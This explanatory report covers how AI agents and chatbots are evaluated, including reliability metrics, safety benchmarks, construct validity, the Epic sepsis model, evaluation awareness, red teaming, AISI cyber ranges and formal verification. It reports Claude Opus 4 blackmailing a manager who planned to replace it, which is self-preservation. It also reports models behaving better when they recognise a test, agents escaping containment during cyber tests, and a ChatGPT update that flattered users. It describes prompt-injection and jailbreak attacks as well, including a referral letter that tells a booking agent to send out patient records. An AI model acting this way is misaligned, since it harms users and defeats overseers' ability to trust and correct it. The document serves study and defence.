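To measure consistency of outcome, the team runs each task several times and calculates the success rate p. The score for the task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task half the time scores 0, the worst possible. If it succeeds nine times in ten, it scores 0.8², or 0.64. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at the task scores 1.

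Rewarding steady failure separates consistency from accuracy. Suppose two agents each complete 50% of their work. One always solves the same half of the tasks and scores 1, so its owner can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. The other has an even chance on every task and scores 0, so its owner has to check everything. The measure overrates erratic agents when there are few runs. With five runs per task, the number the team used, the second agent would average 0.2 instead of 0, because on some tasks four or all five runs would have the same result by luck.

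Repeated runs also show why a high success rate can mislead. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task each time, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five independent attempts, but it will succeed all five times only 59% of the time. One success is enough for a researcher who can pick the best attempt, but a customer whose refund depends on every attempt needs all five to succeed.

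The robustness measures divide the agent's accuracy under difficult conditions by its normal accuracy. If it solves 80% of tasks normally and 60% after someone rewords them, it scores 0.75. A predictable agent should be right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. It should also be less sure about the tasks it fails than the ones it solves, so that people can use its confidence to decide which results to check.

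Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The team also reworded each task five times and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

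Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. All the models were inconsistent to some degree, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Most of the agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request.

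Recent models judged their own chances of success more accurately and broke the rules much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. On GAIA, however, the newest models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse.

The team used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, which is a narrow basis for a conclusion about agents in general. A language model judged the safety violations, and it can make mistakes. Developers have since released stronger models. Still, the finding that accuracy and reliability can change independently doesn't depend on any particular model, and it gives buyers a good reason to ask for repeated runs.

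Newer studies have looked at agents that recover from faults or delegate work to each other. Pan and colleagues reviewed these studies in September 2026 and point out that most use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers inserted. These studies can show how agents fail, but not how often they fail in real use. To measure that, companies would have to record every failure and how much work their agents do, for instance in hours or tool calls. Registries of AI incidents usually don't include the amount of work, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, just as crash reports can't when companies don't publish their mileage.

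### Why averages hide rare catastrophes

A failure rate treats all failures alike. To account for how bad they are, engineers often multiply the probability of a failure by its average severity. Pan and colleagues warn that this average can mislead for agents, because most of their failures do little damage but a few are catastrophic, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

Suppose a shop's agent makes a £10 mistake in one refund out of 100, which costs 10p per task on average. Once in 100,000 tasks, it deletes the customer database, at a cost of £1 million. That adds £10 per task, so deletions account for about 99% of the expected loss. If the shop tests the agent on 10,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that it will see no deletions and conclude that mistakes cost 10p per task, which is about 100 times too low. Yet 10,000 tasks is a large test by current standards.

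Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't make up for rare disasters. But their safety score has a similar weakness, because it combines the frequency and severity of violations in one number. It weights minor violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and severe ones at 1, multiplies the average weight by how often violations occur, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits severe violations in 1%. Few companies would consider those two agents equally safe if the severe violation were deleting a database. The team also reports the number of violations at each level of severity, which is more informative.

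Testers can look for rare disasters more efficiently by creating conditions that make them likely. Reliability engineers call this accelerated testing. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest testing with corrupted memory, misleading web pages and tools the agent has no permission to use. If the shop knows that its agent can reach the delete command in only one task out of 1,000, it can test the agent on 3,000 such tasks. If none goes wrong, the rule of three puts the failure rate in those situations below 0.1%, and the overall rate of deletions below one in a million. With ordinary tasks, the same result would take three million trials.

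The reduction in testing depends on knowing how often the dangerous situation arises and having found every route to it. If the agent can also delete the database through a maintenance script that nobody thought to list, the 3,000 clean tests don't cover it. The shop can also limit the damage, for example by keeping a backup that the agent can't touch, so that a deletion means an afternoon's work instead of a £1 million loss.

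## Do good test results predict safe behaviour in use?

A test that finds no failures in 10,000 tasks predicts how an agent will behave in use only if the tasks resemble those customers will give it and the scoring catches the harm that matters. Most published safety tests of chatbots are benchmarks, and many don't meet one of these conditions. AILuminate, from the non-profit MLCommons, is among the best documented. Its safety test is still at version 1.0 and has public results in English and French.

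### How AILuminate works

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 categories of dangerous content. Five can lead to physical harm: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. Another five cover non-violent crime, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. Whether the last two, sexual content and specialised advice, count as dangerous depends on the product. For most of the crime categories, a reply may describe the crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse it.

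Three suppliers wrote most of the 24,000 English prompts. MLCommons divided the prompts into two sets, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practise on one set, and MLCommons keeps the other secret for the official test. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker, and each test consists of one prompt and one reply.

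Several language models then judge each reply, so that the result doesn't depend on a single company's model. MLCommons trained some of them on replies that three people had labelled by majority vote. It keeps the choice of models secret because a developer could otherwise use the same models as a filter and get a perfect score with a system that isn't perfectly safe.

The score is the percentage of replies that violate the rules, and it determines the grade.

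| Grade | Share of violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times the reference rate |
| Poor | Three times the reference rate or more |

MLCommons sets the reference rate by taking the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download and using the worse of their two scores. Most grades are therefore relative, and a system that hasn't changed can drop a grade if small models improve. A system graded Good is about as safe as a good small model, but its level of risk may still be unacceptable. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft companion test with the same five grades, the line between Good and Fair is at 23.1%, so a system could break the rules in more than a fifth of its replies and still be graded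 Good.

MLCommons tuned the automatic judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they also flag many harmless replies. This matters less for the relative grades, because the same judges grade the reference models, but it could make Excellent very hard to reach. The official test has 12,000 prompts, and Excellent allows 12 violations. If the judges wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless replies, a system that gave only harmless replies would be marked down for 24 violations.

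The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover 15 systems. None was graded Excellent, four were graded Very Good (including Claude 3.5 Sonnet), eight Good (including GPT-4o), two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large was graded Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output, so a grade applies to a particular product set-up and not to the model alone. All 15 models date from 2024, so buyers can learn little from the results about the models on sale now.

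Developers can also prohibit testing or ask for their results to be left out, and the French results list systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose makers did so. On the same page, MLCommons warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad score reveals a weakness but a good score shows only that the test found no critical weakness.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

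In AILuminate's category for specialised advice, the judges check whether medical, legal or financial advice comes with a disclaimer, not whether it is correct. A chatbot that tells a patient to take twice the right dose of a blood thinner can pass if it adds that she should ask a doctor, while one that gives the right dose without the warning fails. Ghosh and colleagues say that the benchmark doesn't cover inaccurate medical advice, but a hospital manager who sees a good grade in a category with this name could easily assume that it does.

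Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them to 522 using keywords and a language model. A team of 29 experts then checked these and reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

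About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because people disagree about what "harmless" means. Fewer than 10% of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Just over half of the papers (53%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

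These percentages are approximate because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the review is mainly about tests of ability.

One way to check construct validity is to compare results from different tests. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, several tests of mathematical reasoning should rank models in broadly the same order. Those rankings should be less similar to rankings from tests of something else.

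Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often produced rankings that were only weakly related, so the safest model on one test may be mediocre on another. Each test may still be accurate, because a concept such as "bias" covers many stereotypes, and a model can avoid one and repeat another. A company therefore can't use a single score to show that its model is unbiased.

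Companies often test their models for bias with BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. Yet the models' rankings on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model has mainly become better at reasoning. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a tool for finding such problems one question at a time.

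### When a safety score mostly tracks ability

Ren and colleagues had raised this concern in 2024 in *Safetywashing*. They collected results from dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis to give each model a single capability score, the weighted sum of its test results that best captures the differences between models. This score accounted for about 75% of the variation in the results.

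Next they calculated how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation was about 0.8 for both ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. It was much weaker for some measures of bias. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to score as less safe, with a correlation of about −0.9.

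Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety. A test that tracks capability still has some value, because patients benefit if more capable models repeat fewer medical myths. But the developer would have got that improvement without doing any safety work, and the score doesn't measure dangers that grow with capability.

Newer results from Desai and colleagues suggest that general ability doesn't explain all safety scores. If every safety benchmark mainly measured ability, they would all rank models similarly, but many of the rankings differ. Buyers therefore need to know how closely scores on each benchmark they rely on correlate with general ability.

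A model can also seem safe because it lacks ability. In a pilot study for AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues tested models on pictures combined with text, such as a photograph of a bleach bottle with the question "Should I drink this?" Some openly available models seemed safe only because they misinterpreted the question. A later version that interpreted it correctly might give a dangerous answer.

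Other benchmarks have become too easy to be informative. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a widely used collection of tests that includes BBQ.

### Leaked test items

Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. A model that has seen a benchmark's test items in training can score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes such exposure more likely.

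To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems in 2024 in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Leaks can inflate some models' scores much more than others'.

MLCommons keeps half of its prompts secret for this reason. It also holds others in reserve, so it can add them later and see whether performance drops. It forbids developers from tuning a system to refuse whole topics from the test, and can ban those who do. But secrecy is hard to maintain, because if a model runs only on its developer's servers, a tester has to send the secret prompts there. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail.

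### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine offers unusually clear evidence of the gap between a developer's figures and how its model later performs, because hospitals record what happens to each patient. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Wong and colleagues published a large independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

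Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

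The table shows the results at the alert threshold they used, which was within the range that Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it would have raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. About seven in eight alerts were false. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients who had not already received timely antibiotics, the group a warning can help most.

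Epic replied that the study was hypothetical and ignored the tuning a hospital has to do before using the model. This is a fair point about the threshold, which a hospital can change. But changing the threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms and doesn't change the area under the curve.

Part of the gap arose because Epic's developers had relied largely on billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

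In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, studied 77,582 hospital stays with the original version of the model. For predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the area under the curve was 0.62. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did no better than chance. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from data that existed because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

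Even so, a weak predictor can help in some settings. In a trial published by Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, 598 patients at an American emergency department received either usual care or care in which doctors and a pharmacist also saw Epic's sepsis warning. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. The Michigan studies tested the model's predictions, while this trial tested what staff did with them. A hospital needs both kinds of evidence, because neither result would have been easy to predict from the other.

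### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a problem when the model behaves better in the test than it would in use.

Needham and colleagues measured this ability directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On the measure that Wong and colleagues used, the best model scored 0.83, which is well above chance but below the 0.92 that people scored.

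This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted. To estimate this, researchers search a model's replies and written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Anthropic found such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the system card, the safety report it published with the model in 2025. The true rate may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

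A model can behave very differently when it says it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked as an email agent at a fictional company and learned that a manager planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed the manager in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the model's belief caused the difference.

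Two other methods provide better evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, edited models' written reasoning. Adding remarks about being tested made the models secretly break rules less often, and removing such remarks made them do so more often. Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had linked to recognising tests. The model then misbehaved more in some tests, though mostly no more than earlier models had. Its good record therefore depended partly on recognising the tests.

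According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model's outputs referred to the situation as a test so often that Apollo thought the results provided little evidence either way without much more work.

A test result can still be valid when the model remarks that it is being tested. For example, a model that identifies a request for bomb instructions as a test and refuses might well have refused anyway. Evaluation awareness matters most when a model could gain from misbehaving and has a reason to hide it.

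### Tests closer to real use

The most direct remedy is to test a model on real conversations. MLCommons decided against recording them, mainly because of privacy. OpenAI, which has a huge number of them, described a partial solution in December 2025. It removed identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and checked these replies for misbehaviour. The models classified these conversations as tests much less often than they did artificial ones.

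Developers without such data can at least simulate longer conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models to see how the models affect people's learning, relationships and health. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 69% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53%. They differed much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful, so a test of helpfulness alone would have missed most of the difference. In 83% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the automatic judge. That level of agreement is high enough to compare groups of models but too low to measure rare failures.

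Realistic tests are riskier with agents, because they may give the agents access to real systems. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems while their usual safeguards were reduced or switched off. Testing on a convincing copy of a company's network is safer, but the copy is expensive to build and the agent may notice what is missing.

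In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users, compares its behaviour with the test results, and expands access only if the two agree. If the system is used a million times a day, 1% of that traffic provides 10,000 real cases. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses would appear about ten times on the first day, whereas a test with 1,000 items has more than a one in three chance of missing it.

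The developer also has to look for the right failures. A ChatGPT update did well in OpenAI's early tests in 2025, but the company withdrew it within days of releasing it because it flattered users. Some harms, such as emotional dependence, take months to develop, and a staged release is not an acceptable way to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

Developers can also use staged releases to learn which tests are worth running. If a developer records each version's test scores and later failures, it can check whether the versions that scored better caused less harm. Psychologists call a test's ability to predict later outcomes its predictive validity. Hospitals can check this for a sepsis model because they know which patients became ill, but a chatbot's developer rarely learns what a user did after a conversation.

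## How is resistance to attack and misuse tested?

A staged release shows how a system copes with ordinary users, who mostly want it to work. The failure rate from ordinary use is a poor measure of security, because attackers keep trying different ways to make the system fail. A shop's agent might delete the customer database once in 100,000 ordinary tasks, but an attacker who discovers which request causes the deletion can send that request every time. Testers therefore have to attack the system themselves.

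### The main kinds of attack

Lin and colleagues describe a security problem as the combination of a valuable asset, an adversary who wants to attack it, and a vulnerability that makes the attack possible. The asset can be the model, its data or the job it does. NIST classifies the attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on systems that learn from data), the current edition of which was published in 2025. The table lists four of the main classes, with examples from a hospital.

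| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Changes what a finished model receives so that it gives a wrong answer | Someone alters a scan so that the X-ray program files it as routine |
| Poisoned training data | Plants misleading material in the data a model learns from | A supplier of training scans slips in some with false labels |
| Theft of models or data | Copies a model, or works out from its answers what was in its training data | An outsider learns that a particular patient's scans were in the training data |
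| Hidden instructions | Places commands in content that an agent reads while it works | A referral letter contains text telling the hospital's booking agent to send out patient records |

Poisoning is especially hard to find by testing the finished system, because a poisoned model can behave normally until it receives an input that only the attacker knows. NIST also has a category for misuse, in which the attacker is a user who wants the model's help with something its developer forbids. Getting round the model's safeguards to do this is called jailbreaking.

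Hidden instructions became a serious problem when companies connected language models to email, files and the web. An agent receives both its owner's orders and the documents it works on as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the field by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft patched in 2025. An outsider's email could cause the assistant to expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything. The same kind of attack on a simple chatbot might produce a misleading answer, but an agent can act on the instructions.

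### Designing a test

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its booking agent, which reads referral letters and arranges appointments, would ever send patient records outside the hospital. The testers first decide what their imaginary attacker knows. An attacker with no inside knowledge can only send letters and watch what happens, while one with a copy of the model can study it for as long as they like. Testers often give themselves more knowledge than a typical attacker would have, because secret details of a system can leak.

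Next they decide what the attacker can reach. Anyone can send the hospital a letter, but only an insider could change the agent's standing instructions, so the hospital may want separate results for each kind of access. They also set a limit on the attacker's attempts, hours or money. A system that withstands an afternoon of attacks may not withstand a month, so a result means little unless this limit is reported with it.

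How testers define a successful attack matters just as much. If the agent tries to send the records and a mail filter stops it, the hospital has lost nothing, but it has learned that only the filter protects the records. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring both how each attack ends and what the agent does along the way, such as how often it breaks a constraint. The testers must also check that the agent still books appointments, because an agent that ignores every letter would pass any attack test. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs.

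Finally, the testers decide whether the attacker may adapt. Replaying a fixed list of known attacks takes little effort and makes it easy to compare versions, but a developer can fix every weakness on the list and leave others in place. Only an adaptive test can show how well the system would resist someone who has seen its defences. OpenAI did both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra. It checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked, then ran its latest automated attackers to look for new ones.

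### Why a small chance per attempt is not small

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 1 − 0.366 ≈ 63%

If an AI agent gives in to 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A hospital that wants to keep that chance below 1% over 100 attempts needs an agent that gives in less than about once in 10,000 attempts. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 test attacks, all of which must fail.

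Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who repeats the same letter may gain nothing, but one who learns from each refusal can raise the chance of success well above 63%. The calculation also covers only one attacker. If many hospitals use the same agent, an attack that works on one may work on all of them, and the attacker can reuse it or sell it.

### What red teams have found

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. One of the largest public exercises was a 2025 competition, described by Zou and colleagues, in which participants attacked 22 AI agents across 44 realistic scenarios. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) got an agent to break its rules, for example by releasing private data or making a forbidden payment. But when the organisers tested a range of models with a selection of the strongest attacks, nearly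 all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. Larger and more capable models were not consistently better at resisting attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also measured how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests, in every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a fortyfold increase. AISI also found large differences between models and between kinds of request, so one developer's progress in one area doesn't show that the whole industry has improved.

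Testers eventually got past every system's safeguards, so a pass-or-fail result is not very useful. The number of hours experts need is more informative, because few people who want to misuse a chatbot have both the skill and the patience. But this measure depends on who is attacking. A better team, or an AI system that automates the search for weaknesses, could cut the time from several hours to minutes even if the safeguards stayed the same.

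### Could the model attack someone else?

A hospital tests its agent to protect the hospital itself. Developers of the most capable models also have to find out whether a model could help attack other people's systems. They usually run these tests with the safeguards off, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They then have to combine the result with a separate measurement of how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

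AISI's first tests of this kind adapted public hacking puzzles. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems, and hardly represented how defenders monitor a network. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text), and its results were still improving at that limit.

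AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both OpenAI models took control of the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

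| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, a small sample but enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

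Irregular, an outside tester, found a similar jump at some levels of difficulty. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

### From the test network to real ones

The conditions of AISI's test limit what its results imply for a real company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists these conditions in detail, and most of them made the attack easier.

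| Condition | Why it matters for a real network |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | The public versions may refuse to attack, so an attacker would first have to get round the safeguards |
| Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion | An alert security team might stop an attack that takes 15 hours |
| A setup error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines | The models could skip a stage that a real attacker would face |
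| One built-in protection was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | A fully protected and updated network might hold out longer |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Most organisations' networks look quite different, and may be harder or easier to attack |

The lack of defenders is the most important of these, but many real networks are poorly monitored too. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that testers from the American cybersecurity agency broke deep into two operators of essential services, and only one noticed and contained the initial intrusion. Real organisations also have careless staff and forgotten machines, which give attackers openings that Zero Energy lacked.

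AISI also did not try to get the best possible result. It noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy doesn't show whether a criminal who already knows a company's weak points would gain a lot or very little from such a model.

The test is strong evidence of what these models can do, and it supports OpenAI's decision to place both at its "Critical" capability threshold. It is weaker evidence of how many companies they will harm. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported a week earlier that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and many used cheap open models or illegally resold access. For most organisations, the immediate danger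 is that attackers will find ordinary mistakes faster. The safeguards on OpenAI's models do not stop attackers who use other models.

### The NIST proof

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can be robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a system from giving forbidden help. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in May. It adapts work by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved.

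In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) first imagines a system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy determines which prompts to block. There are infinitely many prompts to block, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. A checker represents the guardrails and accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement.

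The argument then uses statements of the form "No program of n bits or fewer prints prompt x." Only finitely many programs are that short, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A programmer could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down, so for large n it is far shorter than n bits. It would therefore print a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker can never verify such a statement, even though infinitely many are true.

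Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this last step is harder to accept than the rest. The statements that the checker can't verify concern the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing how long a program must be to print it. A system that blocks every prompt can't be jailbroken, although it is useless. To reach Vassilev's conclusion, one would also have to show that guardrails on a useful system must sometimes depend on statements that likewise can't be verified.

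Real systems limit the length of prompts, so a complete list of prompts to block is possible in principle. Vassilev's version for these systems assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible prompts. This is realistic, because nobody could check every prompt a modern chatbot accepts. Both versions also assume that the system contains something to protect. If a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, or a hospital gives its booking agent no way to send records outside the hospital, a prompt that gets past the guardrails can do less harm.

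Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that a successful attack exists, not how to find one, how many there are, or how much harm they would do. A one-time certificate describes a fixed set of guardrails, and by Vassilev's argument some prompt will defeat them. But an attacker still has to find that prompt, and each update may force them to start again. NIST therefore recommends that organisations keep red teams searching for new attacks, update the guardrails in response, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

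Red-teaming results support this advice better than the proof does. AISI's experts broke every system they tested, but the work took them longer as developers improved their safeguards. A certificate could still be useful if it stated which version the testers attacked, how long they spent and what they were allowed to know. It would need to expire on a set date, or sooner if the system had a major update. Continuous updating also carries a risk, because fixing one weakness can introduce another, as Lin and colleagues point out.

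Vassilev's aim is for new attacks to require more resources than attackers have. The NCSC has already seen AI reduce the resources needed to attack ordinary networks. If the same happens with jailbreaks, developers will have to keep improving their guardrails just to remain as secure as they are now.

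## Can safety be proved mathematically?

Under the Asilomar principles, AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible". The most demanding form of verification is mathematical proof. Testing a program that reads X-rays provides evidence only about the scans tried and, statistically, others like them. In formal verification, engineers prove that the output has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

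*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual definition of a safety proof. For a neural network N, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S, a verifier has to show that N(x) lies outside S for every x in X. X can contain infinitely many inputs, such as every slightly altered version of a scan. The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input that leads to an unsafe output), or stop without an answer.

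### Collision avoidance for drones

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to replace the table. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the intruding aircraft and its speed, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

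Earlier checks of the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a dangerous input could still lie between those tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) aimed to rule out such inputs for particular properties.

Each network has 300 units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. In either state the unit does linear arithmetic, which standard solvers handle well. The difficulty is that the solver isn't given each unit's state in advance.

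A toy network with two units shows how splitting a problem into cases can help prove a limit on the output. The network's input x lies between −1 and 1, its units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output y is their sum. The goal is to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each unit's value is at most 1, but adding these limits shows only that y is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is zero or more, the units give x and 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, they give 0 and −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

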